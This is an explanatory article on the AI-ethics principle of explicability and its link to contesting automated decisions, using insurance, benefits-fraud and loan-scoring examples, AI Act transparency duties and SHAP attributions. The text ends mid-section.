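# The Principle of Explicability for AI Decisions and Its Role in Human Intervention

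## What the principle of explicability says

Explicability is a principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). A system satisfies it when its processes, capabilities and purpose are open, and when the people its decisions affect can get an explanation of those decisions to the extent possible. Its best-known wording is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent group of experts wrote at the Commission's request. The guidelines list it alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Explainability is a narrower term, meaning only that someone can state the reasons for a system's output in terms a given person understands. A system can be explainable without being explicable, for instance when the engineers can account for every output but the company tells its customers nothing.

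Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission established the group in June 2018 to write the ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. Its 52 members published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and have no legal force. The group meant them to complement existing law.

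### A refused claim

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives a one-line example of an AI system that misreads a claim for medicine and refuses to reimburse it. Suppose a woman pays for a prescribed drug and sends the receipt to her health insurer. Software reads the receipt, compares it with the terms of her policy and refuses the claim, and nobody at the insurer checks the refusal before the letter goes out. This is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a system makes with no human involvement or only nominal involvement. It would still be automated if a clerk approved every refusal with a click without reading any of them. The woman is the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. It may well have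 bought the software from another company and know little about how it works.

If the letter contains no more than the refusal, she can complain, but she has nothing in particular to complain about. To contest a decision is to challenge it on stated grounds and to get an answer to the challenge. Had the insurer told her that the software took her drug for one that her policy excludes, she could send the pharmacist's confirmation of what she bought, and the insurer would have a question of fact to settle. What she needs at that point is human intervention: a person with the authority to change the outcome re-examines her particular case. An employee who reads the refusal back to her over the telephone is not intervening. (European data protection law contains a right to human intervention for some automated decisions, on conditions of its own.)

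The insurer may be unable to tell her the reason. Many systems derive their rules from past data, and the result can be a black box, a system nobody can explain in terms people can follow. Staff would see only the scanned receipt and the refusal, not how the system got from one to the other.

The group used the example to argue that the right remedy depends on what went wrong. Money may be enough if a claim was misread, but after discrimination an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much. The woman cannot tell which happened to her until somebody explains the refusal.

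### The wording of 2019, clause by clause

The final guidelines of the European Commission's expert group cover the principle in a single paragraph. The group reasons that users will not keep trusting systems whose workings they cannot see. It therefore calls for processes to be transparent, for developers and deployers to communicate a system's capabilities and purpose openly, and for decisions to be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly and indirectly.

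"Processes" is a loose term, but it covers at least how the insurer handles claims: that software reads them, which documents it takes in, and whether anyone checks the result. The insurer can disclose all of this, along with the software's capabilities and purpose, without knowing anything about how the model works internally. For example, the software may be reliable on printed receipts and poor on handwritten ones, and the insurer may have bought it to catch fraud or to hold down payments. These facts are about the system in general, so they are the same for every customer.

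An explanation of a decision is particular to one case. The group said it is owed to people the decision affects only indirectly, on the same terms as the decision subject. In the insurance example, these people might include a husband who shares the household budget or a pharmacy that has supplied the drug on credit. Most arguments about explanation concern only the decision subject, so the principle's wider scope is easy to overlook.

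"To the extent possible" qualifies only the demand about decisions. An insurer that cannot explain a refusal must still disclose that software made it, what the software can do and what it is for. The qualifier also refers only to what is possible and does not mention cost or commercial secrecy. The group does not specify who judges whether an explanation is possible. In practice, the deployer or its supplier will judge first, and both have an interest in the answer.

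The group then connected the principle with human intervention, writing that nobody can duly contest a decision without such information. "Such information" refers to all three demands, and the refused claim shows why it should. The woman has to know that software made the decision, or she will argue with a clerk who had no part in it. It helps her to know that the software is poor at reading handwriting. She also has to know how it interpreted her receipt. The word "duly" means that her challenge needs grounds an official can check and then accept or reject.

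This reasoning implies that some decisions cannot be duly contested, because contesting a decision requires an explanation and an explanation is sometimes impossible. The group saw at least part of this problem. It conceded that nobody can always say why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it, and it wrote that such black-box systems need special attention. Other measures may then be necessary, including traceability (records that let someone follow an error to its source) and auditability (the possibility for others to assess the system), provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. These safeguards are useful, but they don't replace an explanation of an individual decision. An audit might establish that the insurer's software misreads one receipt in fifty without showing whether it misread the woman's.

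The paragraph ends by tying the degree of explicability people need to the context and to how severe the consequences are if the output is wrong. Footnote 33 contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that evaluates whether a convicted person should get parole. A medicine claim falls somewhere between the two, depending on the medicine. The same software could make the same error in refusing to pay for hay fever tablets, which is an annoyance, and in refusing to pay for a cancer drug, which may end the treatment. A deployer that sets one level of explanation for the whole system will therefore give the wrong level in some cases.

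The scale limits explanation to what a situation calls for, and the qualifier separately limits it to what anyone can supply. A simple rule for recommending shoes is easy to explain, but hardly anyone needs the explanation. The more important case is a black box that assesses prisoners for parole, where people need an explanation that is hard to give. For such cases, the group called for special attention and substitute measures, subject to the proviso about fundamental rights. It did not say that nobody should use a system when the stakes are high and no explanation is possible.

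### Fairness and the right to a remedy

Two other passages in the guidelines strengthen the link that the paragraph on explicability makes between explaining a decision and contesting it.

The principle of fairness has a substantive side, which concerns bias and the distribution of benefits and costs, and a procedural side. The group defined procedural fairness as the ability to contest and seek effective redress against decisions made by AI systems and by the humans operating them. People can do this only if the entity accountable for the decision is identifiable and the decision-making process is explicable. An explanation alone does not establish who is accountable. The woman could receive a full account of how the software misread her receipt and still get no redress if the insurer blames the supplier and the supplier blames the way the insurer configured the product.

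In footnote 25, the group matched its principles with articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It linked explicability to the rights relating to justice in Article 47, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. This is thin support for a legal claim, because the group called the two closely linked but did not argue that Article 47 obliges anyone to explain an algorithm's output. The footnote does bear on the black-box proviso, under which substitute measures are acceptable only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. An effective remedy is one of those rights, so one could argue that a deployer should not use a system whose decisions people cannot effectively challenge, though the group did not draw that conclusion.

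The guidelines also contain seven practical requirements, which cover explicability under other names. According to the European Commission's summary, the transparency requirement includes explaining systems and their decisions in a way suited to the stakeholder concerned, and the accountability requirement includes accessible redress. A checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves against all seven requirements followed in July 2020, after a pilot from June to December 2019.

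### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is an ongoing arrangement in which people monitor a system and can override or stop it. It is broader than human intervention, which concerns a single decision. The guidelines distinguish three forms of oversight.

Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. At the insurer, a clerk would see each claim before the letter went out. The group considered this neither possible nor desirable in many cases, and the same presumably applies to an insurer that handles thousands of claims a day. Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, people can intervene during the system's design and they monitor it in operation. For example, someone watches the refusal rate and investigates when refusals for one drug suddenly triple. Under the broader human-in-command arrangement, somebody oversees the system's overall activity,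 including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. They might leave it switched off for certain kinds of claim, give staff some discretion, or keep the ability to override a decision.

These people need different information. The clerk in the loop needs the reasons for the claim on the screen. A colleague who monitors the system can do a good deal with error rates alone, and a manager deciding whether to use the software mostly needs to know its capabilities and purpose. An opaque system therefore most impairs oversight in the loop and any later review of a single decision.

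That later review fits none of the three definitions well. By the time the woman opens her letter, the decision cycle is over. Whoever monitors the refusal rate may never notice one wrong refusal among thousands of right ones, and the person in command can override it only after hearing about it. She reaches a human reviewer through the guidelines' provisions on contesting and redress, so the requirement to explain the decision to her helps her in a way that oversight of the system cannot. In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had dealt more directly with the role of staff. It wrote that good governance includes more or earlier human intervention depending on a system's impact on society, and that people who use a system at work must be free to depart from its recommendations.

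### From bioethics to the expert group

The expert group took the principle from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), and credited them with the concept in a footnote. *AI4People* had proposed it three weeks before the draft came out. AI4People was a European initiative whose scientific committee of 12 experts, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, set out to condense a growing number of AI ethics statements into something manageable. The committee compared six statements, which together contained 47 principles. The six included the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and the five principles of a House of Lords committee.

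The committee made the comparison using the four principles of bioethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in medicine: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Most of the 47 principles fitted these four. But all six documents also contained a demand that the four did not cover, under names such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability. People should be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and colleagues attributed this gap to a difference between the two fields. Bioethicists assume that one can tell the doctor from the patient, but with AI "we" may be either, since a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and only the most expert observers, if anyone, can see how those systems work.

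They called the missing principle explicability and gave it two parts. Intelligibility is the answer to "how does it work?", and accountability is the answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?". Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, added that intelligibility has two audiences: non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and experts, such as product designers or engineers. They also noted that all six documents came from initiatives of global scope or from Western liberal democracies, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks.

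The woman with the refused claim wants to know why the system refused it, which is a different question from how the system works. The committee came closer to her question in its recommendations. It wanted individuals to be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear" explanation of the decision-making process, especially after unwanted consequences, and it wanted legal procedures that would let courts scrutinise algorithmic decisions. It also called for a redress mechanism, possibly with an AI ombudsperson and a guided complaints process modelled on freedom-of-information requests, and expected any such mechanism to depend on the framework for explanations. The committee's term for her position was "post loop": people can be in the loop or on it, and they can also redress an error after the system has acted. The committee had therefore already linked explanation to redress in 2018, but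 as policy advice and not yet as part of the principle.

Between the draft and the final guidelines the expert group rewrote the principle almost completely.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness |
| The system | Auditable, comprehensible and intelligible to people at varying levels of expertise | Transparent processes, openly communicated capabilities |
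| The organisation behind it | People know the intentions of developers and implementers | Openly communicated purpose |
| Decisions | Individuals and groups may request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind them | Explainable to those affected, "to the extent possible" |
| What the information is for | Trust, informed consent | Trust, contesting decisions |
| If no explanation is possible | No provision in the clause | Substitute measures, provided the system respects fundamental rights |
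| Scaling to the stakes | No provision in the clause | By context and severity of an error |

The move from consent to contest is the largest of these changes. General information about a system can be enough for consent, which comes before a decision, but a challenge comes afterwards and needs facts about the case. Consent also presupposes a choice. The woman may have been able to pick another insurer, but an applicant for a state benefit cannot apply elsewhere, so a principle that rests on consent does little for such a person. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had its own doubts about consent in practice, and observed elsewhere in the draft that people on the internet give it "without consideration". The draft clause was also circular, because it treated explicability as a precondition of informed consent and informed consent as a means of achieving explicability.

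The final text of April 2019 made both the qualifier and the idea of a challenge part of the principle itself, but both had already appeared in the draft. The draft's advice to developers used the words "to the extent possible" about designing systems so that someone could trace individual decisions back to their inputs. A passage on the rule of law called for due process by design, under which people could appeal against an AI system's decision or have it reviewed, with human beings at the centre of the procedure.

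The draft entitled individuals and groups to ask the deployer, the developer or anyone else in the supply chain for evidence of the factors that went into a decision. The 2019 paragraph drops this entitlement. It states that decisions should be explainable, but not who may ask for an explanation, whom they may ask, or by when they should have an answer.

### A principle of its own, or a means to the others

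Scholars, mostly medical ethicists, dispute whether explicability should count as a principle. Floridi and Cowls gave it a different role from the start. The four older principles state what is worth having, and explicability enables people to secure it. People need to understand what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm. They need some idea of how it would act in their place before they can sensibly choose to hand a decision over to it. Justice after a bad outcome depends on knowing whom to hold accountable, which depends on knowing why the outcome arose.

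A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia illustrates the first of these dependencies. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They died less often in the data because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed that care. Doctors who can see the rule will spot the mistake, but those who see only a risk score may follow it in good faith and harm patients.

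Critics accept all of this but argue that if explicability matters only because it serves the other four principles, it follows from them and adds nothing. In medicine, the requirement is not hard to derive. A doctor who must avoid harm has to be able to check a system's output. Respect for autonomy already requires informed consent, which a patient cannot give without understanding how the diagnosis was reached. Justice entitles a patient who is refused treatment to a justification. The critics also object that each new principle dilutes the rest and makes conflicts among them harder to resolve, and that the original four owe much of their authority to the belief that nearly everyone shares them.

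Defenders reply that this standard for a principle is too high. On the earlier understanding, the four principles of bioethics were mid-level norms that stood between theory and practice and that people with quite different moral theories could accept. Explicability fits that description because almost any moral theory will hold that professionals should understand the tools whose results they are responsible for. A principle about other principles also has a precedent, since one bioethicist has proposed a duty to keep the standard four from conflicting.

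The critics' strongest remaining argument is the comparison with human beings. Doctors often cannot say how they arrived at a judgement, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions frequently differ from the causes. The critics therefore ask why opacity should be objectionable in software if we tolerate it in a doctor. The defenders answer that an outsider can often work out a human professional's reasons from training, shared norms and the habits of the institution, even when the professional cannot state them. This answer is persuasive for a clerk who applies a written policy, because a reviewer can look the policy up, but it is less persuasive when a professional acts on a hunch.

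The critics seem to be right that medicine doesn't need a separate principle of explicability, since professional duties already oblige doctors to explain themselves. An insurer's claims department or a benefits office has no comparable code, so a separate principle is more useful there. The 2019 guidelines leave open whether explicability matters in its own right. They list it as one of four principles, but the reason they give, that people cannot duly contest a decision without the information explicability provides, supports valuing it as a means.

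If explicability is a means to contesting decisions, a deployer that cannot explain its black box's decisions has to offer another way to get wrong ones reversed. An insurer, for example, could have a person reassess a refused claim while ignoring the software's result. If explicability is a principle in its own right, the insurer still owes something to a customer whose claim it was correct to refuse.

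## Telling people what a system can do and what it is for

A deployer that cannot explain its system's decisions still has to be open about the system's capabilities and purpose. The expert group set out what this involves in its transparency requirement, which is reproduced by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the law and ethics of information technology. People have a right to know that they are interacting with an AI system. Practitioners or end-users should be told what the system can and cannot do, in a way that suits its use. The organisation should also be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions and why it deployed the system.

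An insurer whose software refuses claims has five facts to disclose: that software reads the claims, what the insurer uses it for, how often it is right, where it tends to fail, and how much weight staff give to its result. A woman whose claim was refused needs to know the first fact before she can use the others. A clerk who reviews refusals mainly needs the error rate and the weak spots. A regulator needs all five, with evidence, because hardly anyone else can check whether the insurer's account is true. The weight staff give to the result is probably the hardest fact to state honestly. The insurer may describe the software as advisory in its policy while its clerks accept 99 of every 100 refusals, and claimants need to know how often the clerks accept them.

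The group's sentence on capabilities and limitations mentions only practitioners and end-users. The woman is neither, since she never uses the software. Much of what legislators and developers have since produced has the same gap. It gives the fullest information to the organisation that uses a system, and at most a notice to the person the decision is about. Public registers are the main exception.

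### A notice that a system is in use

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, oblige organisations to tell people that a system is involved. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers systems that interact directly with people, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The provider (the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must design the system so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits the duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange and excludes those that work solely in the background. The chatbot on the insurer's website therefore needs a notice under Article 50, but the software that refuses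 claims does not, even though a refusal matters far more to the customer.

Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them that the system is operating, but the Commission does not require them to say what it is for. The 2019 principle is more demanding because it covers a system's purpose as well as its capabilities. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control. That check must cover the substance of the text, not only its spelling. A similar test would suit automated decisions, where a clerk's click can be counted as a review. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

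Article 26 comes closer to the refused claim. Its eleventh paragraph, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 26*, concerns high-risk systems that make decisions about people or assist in making them. The deployer must inform those people that they are subject to the system's use. Because the paragraph includes systems that only assist, an organisation cannot avoid the duty by having a clerk sign every decision. It applies to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, among them recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. For health insurance the annex mentions risk assessment and pricing, so software that reads claims would probably fall outside it, and the woman might get no notice under either article. (Data protection law has notice duties of its own.)

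The paragraph itself requires only that people be told the system is being used. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the Act but is not binding by itself, adds that they should also be told the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes. Neither disclosure is due yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027.

### Instructions for use

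Deployers are entitled to much more. Under Article 13, a provider must supply a high-risk system with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, contains a long list of what they must cover at a minimum:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with robustness, cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
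- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- when appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and test data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight
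- practical matters such as planned changes, hardware, maintenance and logs

Under Article 13, a provider must always state a system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. It can leave out performance for particular groups, or help with explaining an output, if it judges either inappropriate or inapplicable. The article does not prescribe a metric for accuracy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

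Article 13 does not give the subject of a decision a right to see the instructions. The instructions may still help that person indirectly, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to use the information in the instructions when it assesses the impact on data protection. A caseworker at a benefits office could read in the instructions that the system handles handwritten forms badly and check those forms herself, but an applicant who had filled in a form by hand would have no way of learning about the problem.

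### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing similar documents well before the AI Act. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, known limits and test results for different groups of people. A system card describes a whole product, including the model, its tools, and its filters and other safeguards, and usually reports safety test results. Developers have largely decided for themselves what to include in either.

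*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures how much the developers of foundation models disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The researchers defined 100 indicators, each worth one point, and scored 13 companies on the flagship model each had in May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, the team and an AI agent searched public documents. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

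The companies' final scores averaged 40.69 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages alone cannot show that disclosure declined, although Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's yearly AI Index, presents the drop that way. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, and the team had made several of the others stricter. For instance, a company earned a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. The set of companies also changed.

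Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report on themselves also fell from 14 to seven, and those that do tend to score higher.

In the detailed results, companies earned 40% of the points for capabilities and 32% of those for risks, a category that also covers limitations. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test material overlapped with the training data, so a high score may partly reflect answers the model had already seen. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. All 13 stated which uses they permit and prohibit. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more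 about capabilities than risks because good test results help to sell a model, while a published risk may increase the developer's liability.

An insurer that builds its claims software on one of these models will know the model's permitted uses but may learn little about where it fails. Help Net Security notes that buyers without this information depend more on their own tests before deployment and on monitoring afterwards. The index does not cover what the insurer tells its customers.

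A legal duty to publish may not be enough to change developers' habits. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five summaries and passed four, all from smaller or open-source projects. They found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

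### Public registers

Anyone can look up a public register, including someone who has just received a refusal. In Britain, public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a record describes a tool's purpose, the data it uses, its performance, any fairness assessments and measures against risks.

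The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has existed since the beginning of 2022, and the government made it mandatory for central government in 2024. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. About six therefore dated from the more than two years when publication was largely voluntary. Making the standard mandatory seems to have worked in this case, perhaps because the government was regulating itself.

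The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By the end of 2025 the government had also published records for all the in-scope tools that its departments had identified as of March that year. The register may still be incomplete, because the exercise left out the public bodies attached to departments and could not include tools that departments had overlooked. Under *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, bodies may also withhold information that risks endangering safety, prejudicing law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or letting people game a process. Several of these reasons could apply to software that looks for benefit fraud.

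The Netherlands has an Algorithm Register for government. In a 2025 planning letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a ministry set the aim of updating the register by March 2026 to include every algorithm then considered impactful. In a separate letter to the Tweede Kamer that year, the government reported that it had asked its central audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Checking completeness is harder than counting entries because the auditors must first know which algorithms are in use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has observed that the organisations furthest ahead on transparency are often public bodies. Smaller organisations lag behind more often, which the authority attributes to their limited capacity to manage the technology.

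Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Researchers led by the University of Sydney examined how well they comply, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies' statements were neither easy to find nor informative. Counting published statements would therefore not show whether they inform anyone.

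The EU has chosen a stronger incentive to register high-risk systems in its own database. Once the postponed rules apply, public authorities must not use such a system if they find that it is missing from the database.

### What "95% accurate" hides

A correct statement about a system's accuracy can still mislead readers. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 cases, 1% of them fraudulent, and uses software to flag possible fraud. The software catches 90% of the fraudulent cases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent cases and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are right.

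The supplier can still describe this software as 95% accurate because, out of 10,000 cases, it correctly classifies 90 frauds and 9,405 honest ones. Almost all of these correct classifications are honest cases. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the cases are honest.

A reviewer who knows only the 95% figure may well assume that 19 out of 20 flags are right. If she also knows the 15% figure, she will expect to clear about 85 of every 100 people flagged. A flag is still a useful reason to open a file, because a flagged case is about 15 times as likely as the average case to be fraudulent, and only about one in 940 unflagged cases is. But if reviewers at this office confirmed nine out of ten flags, their manager would have grounds to suspect that they were not really checking.

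The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common fraud is, even if the software and its two error rates stay exactly the same:

| Fraud among 10,000 cases | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |

If a supplier tested the software on files that staff already found suspicious, and one in ten of those files was fraudulent, it could truthfully report that two flags in three were right. An office that then ran the software on every claimant would get results like those in the middle row. The supplier cannot know the office's fraud rate in advance, so even thorough instructions under Article 13 can give only the two error rates, and the office has to work out what share of its flags will be right. The office's fraud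 rate and the supplier's 90% will both be estimates, because undiscovered frauds do not appear in the records.

The 5% is also an average. Suppose that 990 of the honest claimants filled in the form in a second language, and that the software wrongly flags 198 of them (20%). If it also flags 297 of the other 8,910 (about 3.3%), the total is still 495. Honest claimants who used a second language are then six times as likely to be flagged as the others, but the overall error rate does not show this. Article 13 requires group figures only "when appropriate", and they are surely appropriate for a fraud system used on the general public.

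The harm from the 495 errors depends on what the flag is for. If the office uses it to select files for a second look, most of the honest people will suffer a delay at worst. If the office suspends payments as soon as a flag appears, 495 honest people lose their income so that it can stop 90 frauds. The public therefore needs to know the purpose as well as the error rates. Publishing both wouldn't help fraudsters much because neither reveals what triggers a flag, so the worry about gaming is a weak reason to withhold them.

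A man whose payments have stopped could use these figures to argue that the office should not have acted on a flag alone, but not to show that his own flag was a mistake, because each of the 90 people who did commit fraud could cite the same 15%. To clear himself, he would have to know what in his file set off the flag, perhaps a change of address or a payment from abroad. The 2019 guidelines nevertheless include communication about capabilities among the substitutes for explaining a black box.

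## Explaining a single decision

People who receive an adverse decision want to know which facts in their file led to it. A deployer can tell them in three main ways. If the model is simple enough, staff can read the reasons directly from it. Otherwise, they can use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different to change the decision. Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has given its output.

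*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three uses for an explanation: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change so that the next application succeeds. An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another, as a small loan model shows.

Suppose that a bank gives every applicant a score:

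score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 12 × missed payments − 0.2 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the applicant's debt as a percentage of that income. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 55. One applicant earns €30,000, has one missed payment on record and a debt ratio of 40%. Her score is 50 + 15 − 12 − 8 = 45, so the bank refuses her.

### Reading the reasons off the model

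Lenders call a model like this a scorecard. To explain the refusal, the bank needs only the formula and the applicant's file. It works through the sum and gets a list of points that the applicant could check by hand: 15 for her income, minus 12 for the missed payment and minus 8 for her debts. Lundberg and Lee observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it.

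Lenders usually send applicants reason codes rather than the scoring formula. These are short standard phrases, such as "missed payment on record", for the inputs that did most to lower the score. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), American law has, since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, required a creditor that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons". If the creditor uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules discourage discrimination, because a creditor free to give any harmless-sounding reason could hide a refusal based on a protected characteristic. They also help consumers improve their applications or correct errors in them.

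Choosing the principal reasons takes some judgement even when anyone can read the model. If the bank counts the points deducted, it will list the missed payment (12) and the debt ratio (8) and leave out income, which added points. If it compares the applicant with its average applicant instead, her low income may account for as much of her shortfall as her debt ratio does.

### Dividing up the score

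Feature attribution compares an applicant's score with the average score. The software takes the model, the applicant's file and data on other applicants, and returns one number for each input. These numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €34,000, has 0.25 missed payments and a debt ratio of 30%, which gives a score of 58. The refused applicant scored 13 points lower, and the attribution has to divide those 13 points among the three inputs.

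SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, does this with Shapley values. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a jointly earned sum among the players. Imagine that the software learns the facts about the applicant one at a time. Before it has any of them, its estimate is the average score of 58, and each new fact moves the estimate up or down. The size of the move can depend on which facts the software already has, so the Shapley value of a fact is its average effect over every order in which the facts could arrive:

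$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *i* is the input in question, and *S* is any group of inputs that does not contain *i*. The term *f*(*S*) is the estimated score when the software has only the inputs in *S*. The square brackets contain the change in that score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the members of *S*, and no other inputs, come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 if *i* comes first, 1/3 if *i* comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which *i* comes second.

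For the scorecard the order makes no difference. The missed payment lowers the estimate by nine points whether or not the software already has the debt ratio. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model, if one treats the inputs as independent, each Shapley value is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Share of the gap |
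|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | +0.5 | 30 | 34 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −12 | 1 | 0.25 | −9 |
| Debt ratio (%) | −0.2 | 40 | 30 | −2 |
| Score | | 45 | 58 | −13 |

The missed payment lowered the applicant's score the most, but she could still draw the wrong conclusion from the table. If she adds the nine points back to her 45, she gets 54, one point short of the threshold of 55, and she may decide that the missed payment made no difference to the outcome. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 57. The attribution compares her with an average applicant, who has a quarter of a missed payment, so it counts only three quarters of hers. It also leaves out the threshold.

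The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank deducts another six points from anyone who has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 35%, which would bring the applicant down to 39. The extra deduction appears when the software receives the second of these two facts, whichever it is. Averaging over the orders, with the average applicant's values standing in for missing facts, assigns three points of the deduction to each, so the shares become −2, −12 and −5. These numbers don't show that the deduction came from a combination. The applicant would see −5 beside her debt ratio and not know that lowering it from 40% to 35% would gain her seven points.

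Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's actual output. A missing input must get no share. And if someone changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. These are sensible conditions for dividing a sum, but they do not guarantee that the division answers an applicant's question. Exact calculation also becomes expensive, because the number of groups doubles with every added input, so software normally estimates the values. (An attribution for a complex model can be unfaithful to the model, and different methods can conflict.)

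SHAP values still have to be put into words for the customer. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a refusal letter that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values for a case in a German credit dataset. The letter says that the system estimated a 70% likelihood of credit risk, above the 25% limit for approval. The main reason it gives is the length of the loan, 48 months against an average of about 18 among approved applicants. It then cites a low checking account balance and says that the customer's credit history counted in their favour. The letter passes the researchers' checks on the values, their signs and their order.

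This is much easier to read than a table of numbers, but the customer still cannot tell whether the bank would have approved a loan over 36 months. The letter also states that longer loans increase the perceived risk of default, which is a general claim about the model that the shares for one customer cannot establish.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues proposed to answer the customer's question directly. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 whom the bank would have accepted at £45,000. To find such a statement, the software needs the applicant's file, a target result, a way of scoring altered files, and a measure of how far an altered file is from the real one. It then searches for the nearest file that reaches the target:

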